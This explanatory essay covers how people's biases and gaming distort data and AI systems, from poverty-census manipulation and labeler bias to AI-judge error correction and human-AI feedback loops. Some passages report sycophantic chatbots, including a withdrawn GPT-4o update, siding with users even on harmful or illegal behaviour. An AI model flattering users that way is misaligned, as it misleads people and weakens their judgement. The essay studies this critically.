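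Singh and colleagues present evidence of selective publication, but the motive for it is inferred. A company that only wanted to make a better product might also have tested many versions and released the best one.

### Everyday users and flattering chatbots

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's advice can reword the question or ask for a new answer. Experiments that measure whether people do this more often after unwelcome advice are hard to find. The closest evidence is the requests at Meta, but those came from people who had a product to launch at work.

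To test for gaming, researchers could ask people to describe a quarrel and then randomly show them an answer that either supports or criticizes them. The two kinds of answer would have to be equally long and well argued. If people asked for a new answer more often after criticism, that would be direct evidence of gaming.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. It said this addition, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had not tested specifically for flattery before release.

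This is the company's own diagnosis, and it doesn't require any user to have gamed the system. A person who clicks thumbs-up after a compliment may just have enjoyed it, but someone who clicks thumbs-down on an answer he knows is right, because he doesn't want to hear it, is gaming. The training data contain the clicks but not the reasons for them, so nobody can tell how much of the feedback was gaming.

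*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined chatbots' advice on personal conflicts. Mountain View Voice (2026) reports that the study covered 11 models and later appeared in *Science*. Chatbots sided with users more often than other people did, even when users described harmful or illegal behavior. According to Stanford University (2026), users became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but still preferred the agreeable chatbots.

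That preference could lead people to game a chatbot, although the study doesn't show anyone doing so. A flattering chatbot makes gaming less necessary, because users are likely to get the answer they want on the first try.

### Remedies

For Colombia's second Census of the Poor, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire, kept the scoring formula secret, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover welcome these changes but don't measure their effect, and they cite a study that found individuals manipulating the second census too. A family can still benefit from hiding its television without knowing exactly how many points it is worth. Secrecy also prevents honest families from checking whether their score is correct.

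Outside scrutiny seems to help a little. In the first census, the jump at 47 was smaller in places with more community organizations or higher newspaper circulation. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure went with a jump only 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller.

Scientists often guard against selective analysis by preregistering a study, which means publishing the plan before they collect the data. This works less well when a language model produces the data, because a researcher can privately try 50 prompts, choose the one that gives the result he wants, and then register it as his plan. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that he register his prompts, analysis and a list of eligible future models, and then use the first eligible model released afterward. He can't have tried his prompts on that model before registering them. During the period they studied, the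 average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

They tested this on the peer reviews and on 100 pairs of food diaries, where models had to pick the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. A combination of model, prompt and settings counted as "hacked" if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. Of the hacked combinations, 73.9% for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries fell below the threshold with the next model. When Thomas and colleagues preregistered their own experiment, six of seven failed on the next model.

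The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. In the experiment, 44 of the 184 usable results, about a quarter, crossed the threshold. If luck alone decided which ones did, about three-quarters of the hacked combinations would fail with the next model, and roughly that share did. Many of these hacks were probably luck and might also have failed on a new sample of diaries.

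The results for the reviews suggest that some prompts mislead one model after another. Only 12% of all results crossed the threshold, but 26% of the hacked combinations crossed it again with the next model. Preregistering for a future model would not stop someone who had found such a prompt. However, this method doesn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues selected diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected this about as reliably as a second run of the same model.

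Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register every combination of model and prompt in advance and report the results of all of them. Requiring several combinations to agree makes a false result harder to produce. The team also tested 21 ways of using human labels to prevent accidental errors. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers found a false difference about 10% of the time. When they mixed human and model labels without correction, the rate was 30% to 40%. Statistical corrections brought false differences down to normal levels, but increased the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points.

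A reviewer can also check the analyst's work. Bertran and colleagues had a second AI read the full record of each run. It rejected 57% of runs with the most aggressive instructions and 21% of runs with the skeptical ones. The review narrowed the gap between the two groups' conclusions but did not close it. Meta now audits sessions with its agent for searches across time periods, and for data exclusions or test extensions made after someone saw the results. Daley and colleagues don't report whether the audits have reduced such requests.

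A log of every analysis makes it possible to see how unusual the reported one is. Miao and colleagues measure this with what they call the m-value. They have AI agents with different beliefs analyze the same data in thousands of ways, remove the analyses with major errors, and compare the reported result *t* with the rest:

*m* = 2 × min{share of results at or below *t*, share of results at or above *t*}.

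For the question about immigration and welfare, the agents produced 4,392 acceptable analyses for about $100. If 66 of them gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, *m* would be 2 × 66/4,392, or 0.03. Miao and colleagues calculated *m* for the analyses that human teams had reported, and 13.5% had a value below 0.05. If the teams had picked acceptable analyses at random, about 5% would have. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had a value below 0.05.

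Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting, but they are again inferring the motive. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, so some results may look extreme because the humans knew something the agents did not. An unusual analysis can also be the best one. The m-value is therefore more useful as a reason to ask analysts about their choices than as proof that they were aiming for a certain result.

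The forum could learn more about why its moderator changes the threshold by logging each change with the comment on her screen at the time. If her friends write a tenth of the hidden comments but 18 of her 20 changes restore a friend's comment, sarcasm and slang are unlikely to explain the changes.

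## What biased answers and labels do to a model and its users

Suppose the forum's members fall into two groups, A and B, and 10% of each group's posts are abusive. The labelers catch 90% of the abusive posts in both groups. They also wrongly flag 5% of A's harmless posts and 15% of B's, perhaps because they read B's slang as hostile.

| Per 1,000 posts | Abusive posts flagged (of 100) | Harmless posts flagged (of 900) | All posts flagged |
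|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 45 | 135 (13.5%) |
| Group B | 90 | 135 | 225 (22.5%) |

The labels make B look two-thirds more abusive than A. A third of the flagged posts from A and three-fifths of those from B are harmless.

### Why the test doesn't reveal the error

A classifier trained on these labels can learn to treat B's slang as abuse. If it learned the labelers' habits perfectly, it would score 100% on a test set labeled by the same people. A classifier that flagged every abusive post and no others would disagree with 55 labels per 1,000 for A and 145 per 1,000 for B. It would score 90%, so the staff would choose the biased classifier.

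Checking each group separately wouldn't reveal the bias. Measured against the labels, the biased classifier makes no mistakes in either group, while the correct one seems to miss a third of the abuse in group A and three-fifths in group B. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns of such "wrongly perceived fairness".

The staff could instead require the classifier to flag the same share of posts in both groups. If they chose the average, 18%, the classifier would have to flag at least 80 harmless posts per 1,000 from each group, which is worse for A than before. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) cites a similar result by Blum and Stangl, who showed that several common fairness rules fail to correct biased labels and can make predictions worse for most groups.

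A classifier can learn to ignore wrong flags scattered at random, but it learns those that follow a pattern, such as wrong flags on text containing a particular slang word.

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The higher rate could reflect differences in the tweets' content, but labelers who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that some of the original labels were mistakes.

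*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) provides a better comparison because it has a rough reference standard. African Americans fluent in African American Vernacular English labeled the emotions in tweets that used the dialect heavily. Among tweets that the study's reference labels marked as not angry, a popular emotion classifier detected anger in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those in the dialect. The other tweets weren't labeled solely by this group, so some of the gap could come from the difference in labelers.

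Replacing human labelers with language models doesn't remove the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts in the dialect as more toxic. The average difference in toxicity ratings was only 0.09, compared with 0.77 for how professional the texts sounded, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the question.

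Flawed test labels can also exaggerate a gap between groups. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) trained a model to outline tumors in breast scans and scored the overlap with reference outlines from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.040 lower for patients aged 40 or under than for the oldest group when the reference outlines came from expert radiologists, but the gap was 0.056, or 40% larger, when they were drawn by software.

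When the researchers trained a model on the software's outlines and judged it against the experts' outlines, the gap grew to 0.066. They call this a 66% amplification, but they didn't test whether the increase itself was statistically significant. In another experiment, the gap rose to 0.057, and they treated that as no meaningful change.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the effect of wrong labels more directly, by changing correct positive labels to negative ones for a disadvantaged group. Even a weak bias had a sizable effect on fairness. In some cases it was better to leave the group out of the training data than to include it with slightly biased labels, so collecting more data from an underrepresented group can make results worse if the labels are poor.

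### Recovering the true rate

The staff can correct the totals if they know how often the labelers err. Sensitivity is the share of abusive posts that the labelers flag, and specificity is the share of harmless posts that they leave alone. The observed rate is then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

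true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For A, this is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%. For B, it is (0.225 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%, so the apparent difference between the groups disappears. The formula corrects a statistic about the forum, but it doesn't repair the training data because it can't identify which of B's 225 flagged posts are harmless.

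Each group needs its own error rates, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. If the staff corrected both groups' results using the average specificity of 90%, they would get 4.4% for A and 15.6% for B, widening the false gap from 9 points to 11.

The same mistake can occur when an AI judge grades the answers of two models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting the judge's totals with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using a sample that people have also graded. To save work, a developer might estimate the judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions, where two AI judges were much less reliable with one model's answers than with the other's. In one case, reusing the error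 rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

The correction also adds uncertainty, especially when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected rate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, largely because the specificity estimate comes from only 32 women without HIV. If the forum estimated B's specificity from 200 harmless posts, the uncertainty in that estimate alone would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

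Correcting an AI judge's results with very few reference labels can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether items that language models recommended were in a catalog. For one catalog, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that missed most faults and reported none in one batch, so no correction could recover the true rate.

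For abuse, the harder problem is deciding what counts as an error. A panel could relabel a sample, but the formula would then estimate how much abuse the panel would find. If the panel made the same mistakes as the labelers, the labelers would appear to have 100% sensitivity and specificity, and the "corrected" rate for B would still be 22.5%. Showing the panel the existing labels would make it more likely to repeat those mistakes. In the catalog study, the people who supplied the reference labels could see the judge's verdict, which probably made the judge look more accurate than it was.

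Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates when no good reference is available. For B, with the sensitivity kept at 90%, the results are:

| Share of B's harmless posts wrongly flagged | Corrected rate of abuse in B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 20.6% |
| 10% | 15.6% |
| 15% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |

The share can't exceed 22.5%, because a higher share would produce more flags than the labelers gave. Within that limit, the labels are consistent with almost any view of B. Someone who thinks the labelers are fair will conclude that B is more abusive than A, but someone who thinks the labelers misread B's slang can conclude the opposite.

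### When two biases cancel out

Suppose the labelers also worry about seeming prejudiced against B, so they hold back two-fifths of the flags they would otherwise give its members. If they hold back flags equally from abusive and harmless posts, the labels for B change as follows.

| Per 1,000 posts | All posts flagged | Abusive posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 135 | 10 | 45 |
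| Group B, preconception only | 225 | 10 | 135 |
| Group B, both biases | 135 | 46 | 81 |

The labelers miss more than four times as much abuse in B as in the other group and wrongly flag almost twice as many of B's harmless posts. Comparing the totals hides this difference because both groups now have the same rate of flagged posts.

Removing only one of the biases could make the totals look worse. If the staff promised the labelers anonymity, the labelers might stop censoring their answers, and B's rate would return to 22.5%. The staff might conclude that anonymity makes people careless or hostile, when the labelers already had the preconception and had been hiding it. Hiding the authors' names as well would address both biases, as long as the slang didn't reveal the authors' group.

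The two biases can also add up. A labeler may worry more about seeming to tolerate abuse than about seeming prejudiced. If that worry led him to flag one in ten of the posts by B that he would otherwise have passed, B's rate would rise from 22.5% to about 30%.

The AI judge in the catalog study made offsetting errors, as the small model Zephyr did when it labeled hateful tweets. The judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so the overall rate shifted by only 4 percentage points.

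Researchers can look for offsetting errors without a reference standard, but not reliably. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, train a model on part of the data and look for confident predictions that differ from the labels on the rest. They count differences in each direction separately, because a net figure near zero can mean either few errors or many that cancel. The method works best when the model learned mostly from correct labels. If nearly all the labelers misread a slang word, the model will confidently predict the same wrong label.

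### Models that pass a bias back to people

A biased model can also change the people who use it, and their judgments may then become new training data. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested parts of this loop in experiments with 1,401 people.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 judgments labeled 65% of new sets "more sad".

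Fifty new people then did the task with this classifier. They answered first, saw its answer, and could change their own. Before they used the classifier, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they used it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer to the same question, so they weren't simply copying it.

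The human-only comparison replaced the classifier with people. One group studied the original participants' answers and then judged new sets. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original 53%. When another 50 people saw this group's answers, their rate barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

The classifier amplified the bias because its training labels were noisy. Trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the 3 points. Trained on random labels with the same bias, it called every set "more sad". When the faces don't help predict the label, always choosing the more common answer matches 53% of the labels, while guessing evenly matches only half. People's real labels were 63% accurate, and the result fell between these two extremes. Noise that would average out in a survey can therefore increase a model's bias.

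People's beliefs about the source of the answers also affected how much their bias grew. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the classifier's answers came from a person, the bias grew less, reaching 55.3% in the last block. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, it reached 54.6%.

A separate experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

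These experiments don't show a bias growing without limit. In the main experiment, the loop stopped after one turn, because nobody trained a second classifier on the new participants' answers. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect lasts. People can also learn to judge more accurately from an algorithm. In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate one reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

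*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI advice could also reverse a bias. In four experiments, 782 people chose words to describe the character of men and women from photographs. On their own, they tended to choose stereotypically masculine words for men and feminine ones for women. They then repeated the task with new faces and recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. In two experiments, the researchers chose the recommended words themselves. In the other two, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote descriptions based on words the researchers supplied.

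Stereotypical recommendations made people's choices more stereotyped, and counter-stereotypical recommendations reversed people's original leaning. In the second experiment, people's final choices showed 46% of the bias in the stereotypical recommendations but only 29% of the bias in the counter-stereotypical ones. Allan and colleagues conclude that advice spreads better when it reinforces a stereotype.

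People's starting point could explain most of this difference, though, because the percentages measure where people ended up, not how far they moved. If people start with a lean of 8 points toward the stereotype and either kind of advice moves them 38 points, they end up 46 points toward it or 30 points away from it, almost exactly the reported result.

The recommendations also stayed on the screen while people chose, so the experiment shows only that people follow biased advice. Glickman and Sharot's experiment shows that people learn some of the bias themselves. That would be worse for the forum, because a moderator who had learned from the classifier to distrust B's slang would keep flagging it even after the staff repaired the software.

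### When behavior can't reveal a user's bias

Developers who train a model on people's choices usually assume that the choices reveal what people want. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that in some cases a system can't tell a biased user from an unbiased one, however many choices it observes.

Suppose a moderator can choose among four filter settings, which work well 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time. She tries them repeatedly and comes to favor those that seem to work. However, she recognizes a success only 75% of the time, and mistakes a failure for a success 15% of the time. The success rate she perceives for each setting is

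perceived rate = 0.75 × true rate + 0.15 × (1 − true rate),

or 27%, 45%, 51% and 36%. An unbiased moderator on another forum, where the settings really do work at these rates, would have the same experiences and make the same choices with the same probabilities. A system that sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether the moderator is biased or the settings differ. In simulations of such users, even the best possible method was right half the time, no better than a coin toss.

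The same equation links the true rate of abuse to the labeled rate. In both cases, an observer who sees only the distorted result can't separate the truth from the errors. A system that also had data on whether each setting actually worked could detect the bias.

Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which the more confident a user already is, the more likely she is to mistake a failure for a success. Such a user can keep choosing a worse option forever. Over 1,000 simulated choices, the shortfall from always making the best choice was 17 times as large for biased users as for unbiased ones. It is still not known whether this kind of bias could be detected from choices alone.

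If a user is already confident in one option, a system can test for confirmation bias by making that option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user switches, but a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing the same option. In simulations, about 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two kinds of user apart 95% of the time. When users were free to switch, it took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced only about 10 failures.

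The test doesn't work for every bias. If the moderator sometimes overlooks a success but always recognizes a failure, she will react to forced failures just as she would without the bias, so the test can't detect it. The proofs also depend on a particular way of learning from experience, and Biechy and colleagues didn't test the results on people. A real user might stay with a failing option out of habit, or leave because she is annoyed.

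Sixteen failures in a row would drive many users away, and staging them is deceptive. Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited, and recommend tests with consenting users, low stakes and evidence that the users can verify. With its moderator's permission, the forum could mix in comments that a panel had already judged and record which of the filter's successes and failures she recognized. This would estimate her error rates directly, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the panel's judgments.

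## Are these three cognitive biases?

Papers on AI often trace slanted data to cognitive biases. Haliburton and colleagues, for example, attribute labeler bias partly to the cognitive biases of crowd workers, and Gulati and colleagues list social desirability as a cognitive bias. The usual argument is that a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from good reasoning, and that social desirability, labeler preconceptions and gaming all produce systematic errors in data or results, so all three must be cognitive biases.

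The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can put systematic errors into data while reasoning perfectly well. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, distinguish a behavioral bias, in which a person makes one kind of error more often than another, from a cognitive bias, in which his beliefs depart systematically from those that Bayes' rule would give him. Unequal costs can produce a behavioral bias in someone whose beliefs are accurate. In the simplest version of their model, a person who wants to keep his expected costs low should act to avoid the costlier error whenever the probability that he is facing it exceeds

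1 / (1 + *z*),

where *z* is how many times as costly that error is as the other one.

Suppose the forum fines its labelers nine times as much for missing an abusive comment as for flagging a harmless one. To minimize his fines, a labeler should flag any comment with more than a 10% chance of being abusive. Given 100 comments that each have a 12% chance, he flags them all and gets about 88 wrong, even though he judged every comment's chance correctly. Passing them all would mean only about 12 mistakes, but he would be fined as much as for 108 wrong flags. Smaller differences in fines also matter. The cutoff is 50% when the fines are equal, and it falls to 25% when the fine for missing an abusive comment is three times the fine for a wrong flag.

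A biased method can also produce an unbiased result. A book review in Public Discourse (2023) mentions a city that happens to be a perfect cross-section of the United States. A careless researcher who surveyed only that city would still get an unbiased result.

### Three people, with and without self-deception

A bus driver who smoked cannabis last weekend tells a survey that he doesn't use drugs. He thinks there is a 1% chance that his employer will see his answers and fire him, which would cost him $20,000, so the expected cost of honesty is $200. Helping the survey is worth perhaps $5 to him. If he is right about the 1%, his false answer is prudent. If the real risk is one in a million, he is mistaken about the survey's privacy but gives the same answer, so nobody could tell from the answer alone whether his beliefs are accurate. McKay and Efferson show that this problem is general, because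 many combinations of beliefs about the facts and the potential losses lead to the same behavior.

A labeler for the forum knows the true rates of abuse among Orange and Blue supporters, so he marks the joke about the nurse as abusive only when an Orange supporter wrote it. He may be breaking the rules of his job, which require him to judge the comment itself, but his estimate for each comment follows Bayes' rule.

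A town official in Colombia knows that a family scored 52 on the poverty census, just above the limit of 47. He changes some of their answers so that they score 46. This is dishonest and may also be kind, but he doesn't believe anything false.

Now suppose that all three deceive themselves. The driver decides that people who smoke only on weekends don't really use drugs, so his answer is self-deceptive enhancement. The labeler dislikes Orange supporters, remembers their worst comments, and sincerely believes that 90% of what they write is abusive, although the true figure is 60%. The official rereads the forms of families he likes, looking only for answers that make them seem too rich, and thinks he is correcting mistakes. The data are about as wrong as before, but all three people now have cognitive biases, because their beliefs depart from their evidence in a consistent direction.

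Each tendency therefore includes some cases of cognitive bias and some of sound reasoning. The usual argument would hold if "cognitive bias" meant any systematic error in people's answers, but the term would then cover deliberate lies. It would also no longer distinguish people who need to reason better from people who need a stronger incentive to tell the truth.

### Bias as a broken symmetry

A broader definition of bias might still cover all three tendencies. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. This seems to cover too much. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the example of consistently mispronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle", which departs from a standard but isn't a bias. Kelly responds that typical biases violate a standard of symmetry, which requires treating like cases alike. For example,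 a judge violates this standard by convicting members of one ethnic group on weaker evidence than it takes to convict others.

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, apply this idea to AI and define bias as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Such a bias need not be bad. For example, a hospital's records show more prostate cancer in men than in women because the actual rates differ. Waters and Honenberger argue that an unacceptable bias has at least one of three faults: it misrepresents something, it is unfair, or it breaks an ideal for how a process should work, such as the rules of probability.

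All three tendencies fit this definition. Because of people like the driver, the survey counts nonusers correctly but some users wrongly. The labeler gives the same joke different labels, and the official gives equally poor families different scores. Fitting the definition makes these tendencies biases, but not necessarily cognitive biases. Waters and Honenberger place cognitive biases mainly among departures from an ideal process of reasoning, and the driver, the labeler and the official depart from that process only when they deceive themselves.

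The definition also doesn't settle the dispute about the labeler, who treats identical jokes differently but treats cases that are equally likely to be abuse the same way. The dispute is about which similarity matters, and someone still has to decide that.

The symmetry standard also has trouble with errors that affect every group equally. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book, describes a basketball referee who always makes the same wrong call, equally often against both teams. He seems incompetent, not biased. The same is true of labelers who flag 5% too many harmless comments from every group, since they favor nobody. Waters and Honenberger would still call this a bias, because they also count a mismatch between data and reality as an asymmetry. But then "girdle" is an asymmetry too, and the symmetry standard excludes very little. They reject defining bias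 as any deviation from a standard because that would make every crime a bias, but their own definition seems open to a similar objection.

Philosophers also disagree about whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Berker (2025) argues in *Comments on Kelly* that Kelly should not have posited one. If Berker is right, the hospital's records are asymmetrical but not biased.

Johnson favors a different account, in which a bias is whatever lets a mind or a program choose between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well. For example, our visual system assumes that light comes from above, so we see a shaded circle as a bump instead of a hollow. The labeler uses a base rate in the same way when a joke is ambiguous. This account separates the labeler from the driver and the official, who have no such choice to make because they already know the truth. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* that this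 is not the best way to understand many standard cases of bias. An official who knowingly favors one family looks like such a case.

### When a wish changes the reasoning

Psychologists call the self-deceived versions motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. Someone with a preferred conclusion searches his memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that he would have found others if he had wanted the opposite. In some of the studies the paper reviews, people were more likely to use base rates when these supported the conclusion they wanted. A labeler who knows accurate base rates can therefore still be biased if he remembers to use them only for Orange supporters and not for Blue ones.

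Kunda argues, though, that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would seem plausible to a neutral observer. The driver can tell himself that a few weekends don't count, but this would be much harder if he smoked every morning. The same limit helps to interpret the Colombian records. An official might persuade himself that one family's form understated its poverty, but he could hardly believe that thousands of people from different neighborhoods all deserved the same score.

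Wanting a conclusion may work much like expecting it. Kunda suggests that a wish may only lead people to ask whether the conclusion is true, and that they then look for confirming examples out of ordinary habit. In one study, people who were asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behavior, and rated themselves as more extraverted, than people who were asked whether they were introverted. If Kunda is right, a moderator who wants to clear her friend and a labeler who expects abuse from Orange supporters may both make the mistake of looking for examples that confirm their conclusion.

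Kunda acknowledges that most of the evidence for this mechanism is indirect. People who list memories that match a desired self-image may just be trying to look good to the researcher, which would be social desirability bias instead of motivated reasoning. But they also recall such memories faster, which is harder to fake.

### When the supposed bias is sensible

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, argues that researchers are themselves biased toward seeing systematic biases where there is only random error or no error at all. He accepts that people make mistakes, but objects that researchers often compare people with a rule of logic or statistics without checking whether that rule is a sensible standard for the situation. He also objects to blaming cognitive biases for the effects of bad incentives. For instance, an article from Deutsche Bank's research arm attributed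 the financial crisis to 17 cognitive biases instead of the recklessness of banks.

*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) examines a case of this kind from research on AI. Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, with advice from an AI. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the tests that followed, the AI was only about 60% accurate. When its advice was wrong, workers who had the AI did worse than those who didn't, and the researchers called this anchoring bias.

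Collins replies that the workers had good reason to trust the advice. When it was correct, they did better than unaided workers. The changes that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow correct advice, so overall accuracy hardly changed. To call the workers biased, the researchers would have needed to work out what a sensible person would do with the same information and show that the workers did something else.

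The same objection applies to labelers who guess the majority's answer because the forum ranks them by agreement, since they are responding sensibly to a bad rule. But an answer can be sensible for the person who gives it and still spoil the data. A habit that is often useful may also not have been useful in a particular case, so Gigerenzer's argument doesn't rule out a bias, though it is a reason to check before diagnosing one.

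### Tracing AI biases to four mental shortcuts

Vakali and Tantalaki (2024), in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, go further than most lists by trying to identify which habits of thought cause which AI biases. They start from four mental shortcuts: anchoring, representativeness (judging something by its resemblance to a typical example), availability (judging by how easily examples come to mind) and affect (deciding by feeling). They match these to seven AI biases, from unrepresentative training data to using a system for something its designers didn't intend.

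None of the seven categories closely matches social desirability, labeler preconceptions or gaming. Wrong labels fall partly under "measurement bias", which covers poor choices of features and labels. A moderator who games a threshold might fall under unintended use, but Vakali and Tantalaki mostly explain that category by people trusting a system too much, whereas this moderator distrusts the system when its results don't suit her.

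They built the mapping from published research and examples, call it preliminary, and leave experiments to later work. It also gives most of the AI biases two or three possible causes. For example, it links poor choices in model design to representativeness, availability and affect, so evidence for any one of the three would seem to confirm the mapping.

The link between availability and unrepresentative data is also questionable because it relies on two senses of "available". Vakali and Tantalaki say that developers prefer datasets that are easy to obtain, but the availability heuristic concerns what comes easily to mind. A team that knows its photographs are unrepresentative but can't afford better ones has made no error of judgment.

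To test this link, researchers could give teams a choice of two datasets that cost the same and are equally easy to use, where one is clearly more representative. Half the teams, chosen at random, would first spend an hour working with the less representative dataset so that it came to mind more readily. If those teams chose it more often, and their models then did worse for the groups it left out, that would be some evidence for the mental shortcut. If the teams chose the more representative dataset once the prices were equal, cost would be the more likely explanation.

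The teams must also lose something by making the wrong choice. McKay and Efferson explain why with an experiment in which people predicted the next event in a random sequence. People guessed as if successes came in streaks, but this doesn't show that they believed it. Every way of guessing paid equally well, so someone who knew the sequence was random could have guessed the same way. An experiment can show a cognitive bias only if biased and accurate beliefs would lead to different choices.

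### Inferring the cause from the remedy

Better reasoning should help if people give wrong answers because they reason badly, but researchers have to change the consequences if people do it out of prudence or for a reward. The following predictions cover both people who know their answer is wrong and people who believe it.

| Change | If the person knows the answer is wrong | If the person believes it |
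|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Error shrinks | Little change |
| Reward for accuracy | Error shrinks if the reward is large enough | Error shrinks if the person knows a better method |
| Training, or considering the opposite | Little change | Error may shrink |
| Hiding the author's name or the result | Error shrinks | Error shrinks |

Hiding information such as a name is a good remedy because people can't act on what they don't know. But it works whether they would have acted out of prejudice, calculation or an accurate base rate, so its success doesn't show that the cause was a cognitive bias.

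A remedy can also fail because it is the wrong kind of training. In studies that Kunda reviews, people judged research more harshly if it contradicted their views. Telling them to be objective didn't help, but the difference disappeared when they considered how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result. Johnson argues that correcting the same stereotype may take argument if it lies in a person's beliefs, but practice with contrary examples if it lies in their perception. So if a simple warning fails, that is weak evidence that reasoning isn't the cause.

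The right training can work very well. Gigerenzer reports that only 21% of 160 gynecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. After they learned to restate the problem in whole numbers of women instead of probabilities, 87% could. He uses this result to argue against the idea that biases are as hard to correct as optical illusions. The result also confirms that the doctors' original errors came from their reasoning, since nobody had changed their incentives.

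Social desirability seems to come more from prudence and embarrassment than from a cognitive bias. University graduates answered questions about their own records more accurately when they had more privacy. Privacy taught them nothing about those records, so at least some of the false answers were deliberate. But even on the private web form, many still denied having performed poorly. They may have forgotten, deceived themselves or distrusted the form, so the other false answers may not have been deliberate.

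The evidence on labelers leans toward beliefs and habits of judgment, though less clearly. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for accuracy made no difference, which would be surprising if workers had known the right answers and held them back. Workers did correct the AI less when corrections took more effort, so incentives had some influence. In research that Kunda describes, people relied less on ethnic stereotypes in grading essays when they expected their judgments to matter or be scrutinized. This suggests that haste was part of the problem, but people who expect scrutiny might also hide a stereotype.

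Timing can help to separate these explanations. In some experiments on other judgments, people who were told they would have to justify themselves made fewer errors, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. This suggests that they thought more carefully rather than adjusting their answers afterward. The forum could promise labelers anonymity after they had read a comment and made up their minds. If their labels changed, they had been adjusting their answers.

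Even if preconceptions affect labels through labelers' beliefs, those beliefs may be reasonable. To test this, the forum could tell labelers the true rates of abuse, in whole numbers of comments, and see whether their labels changed to match. A labeler who was only misinformed should adjust, while one with a strong confirmation bias might find reasons not to.

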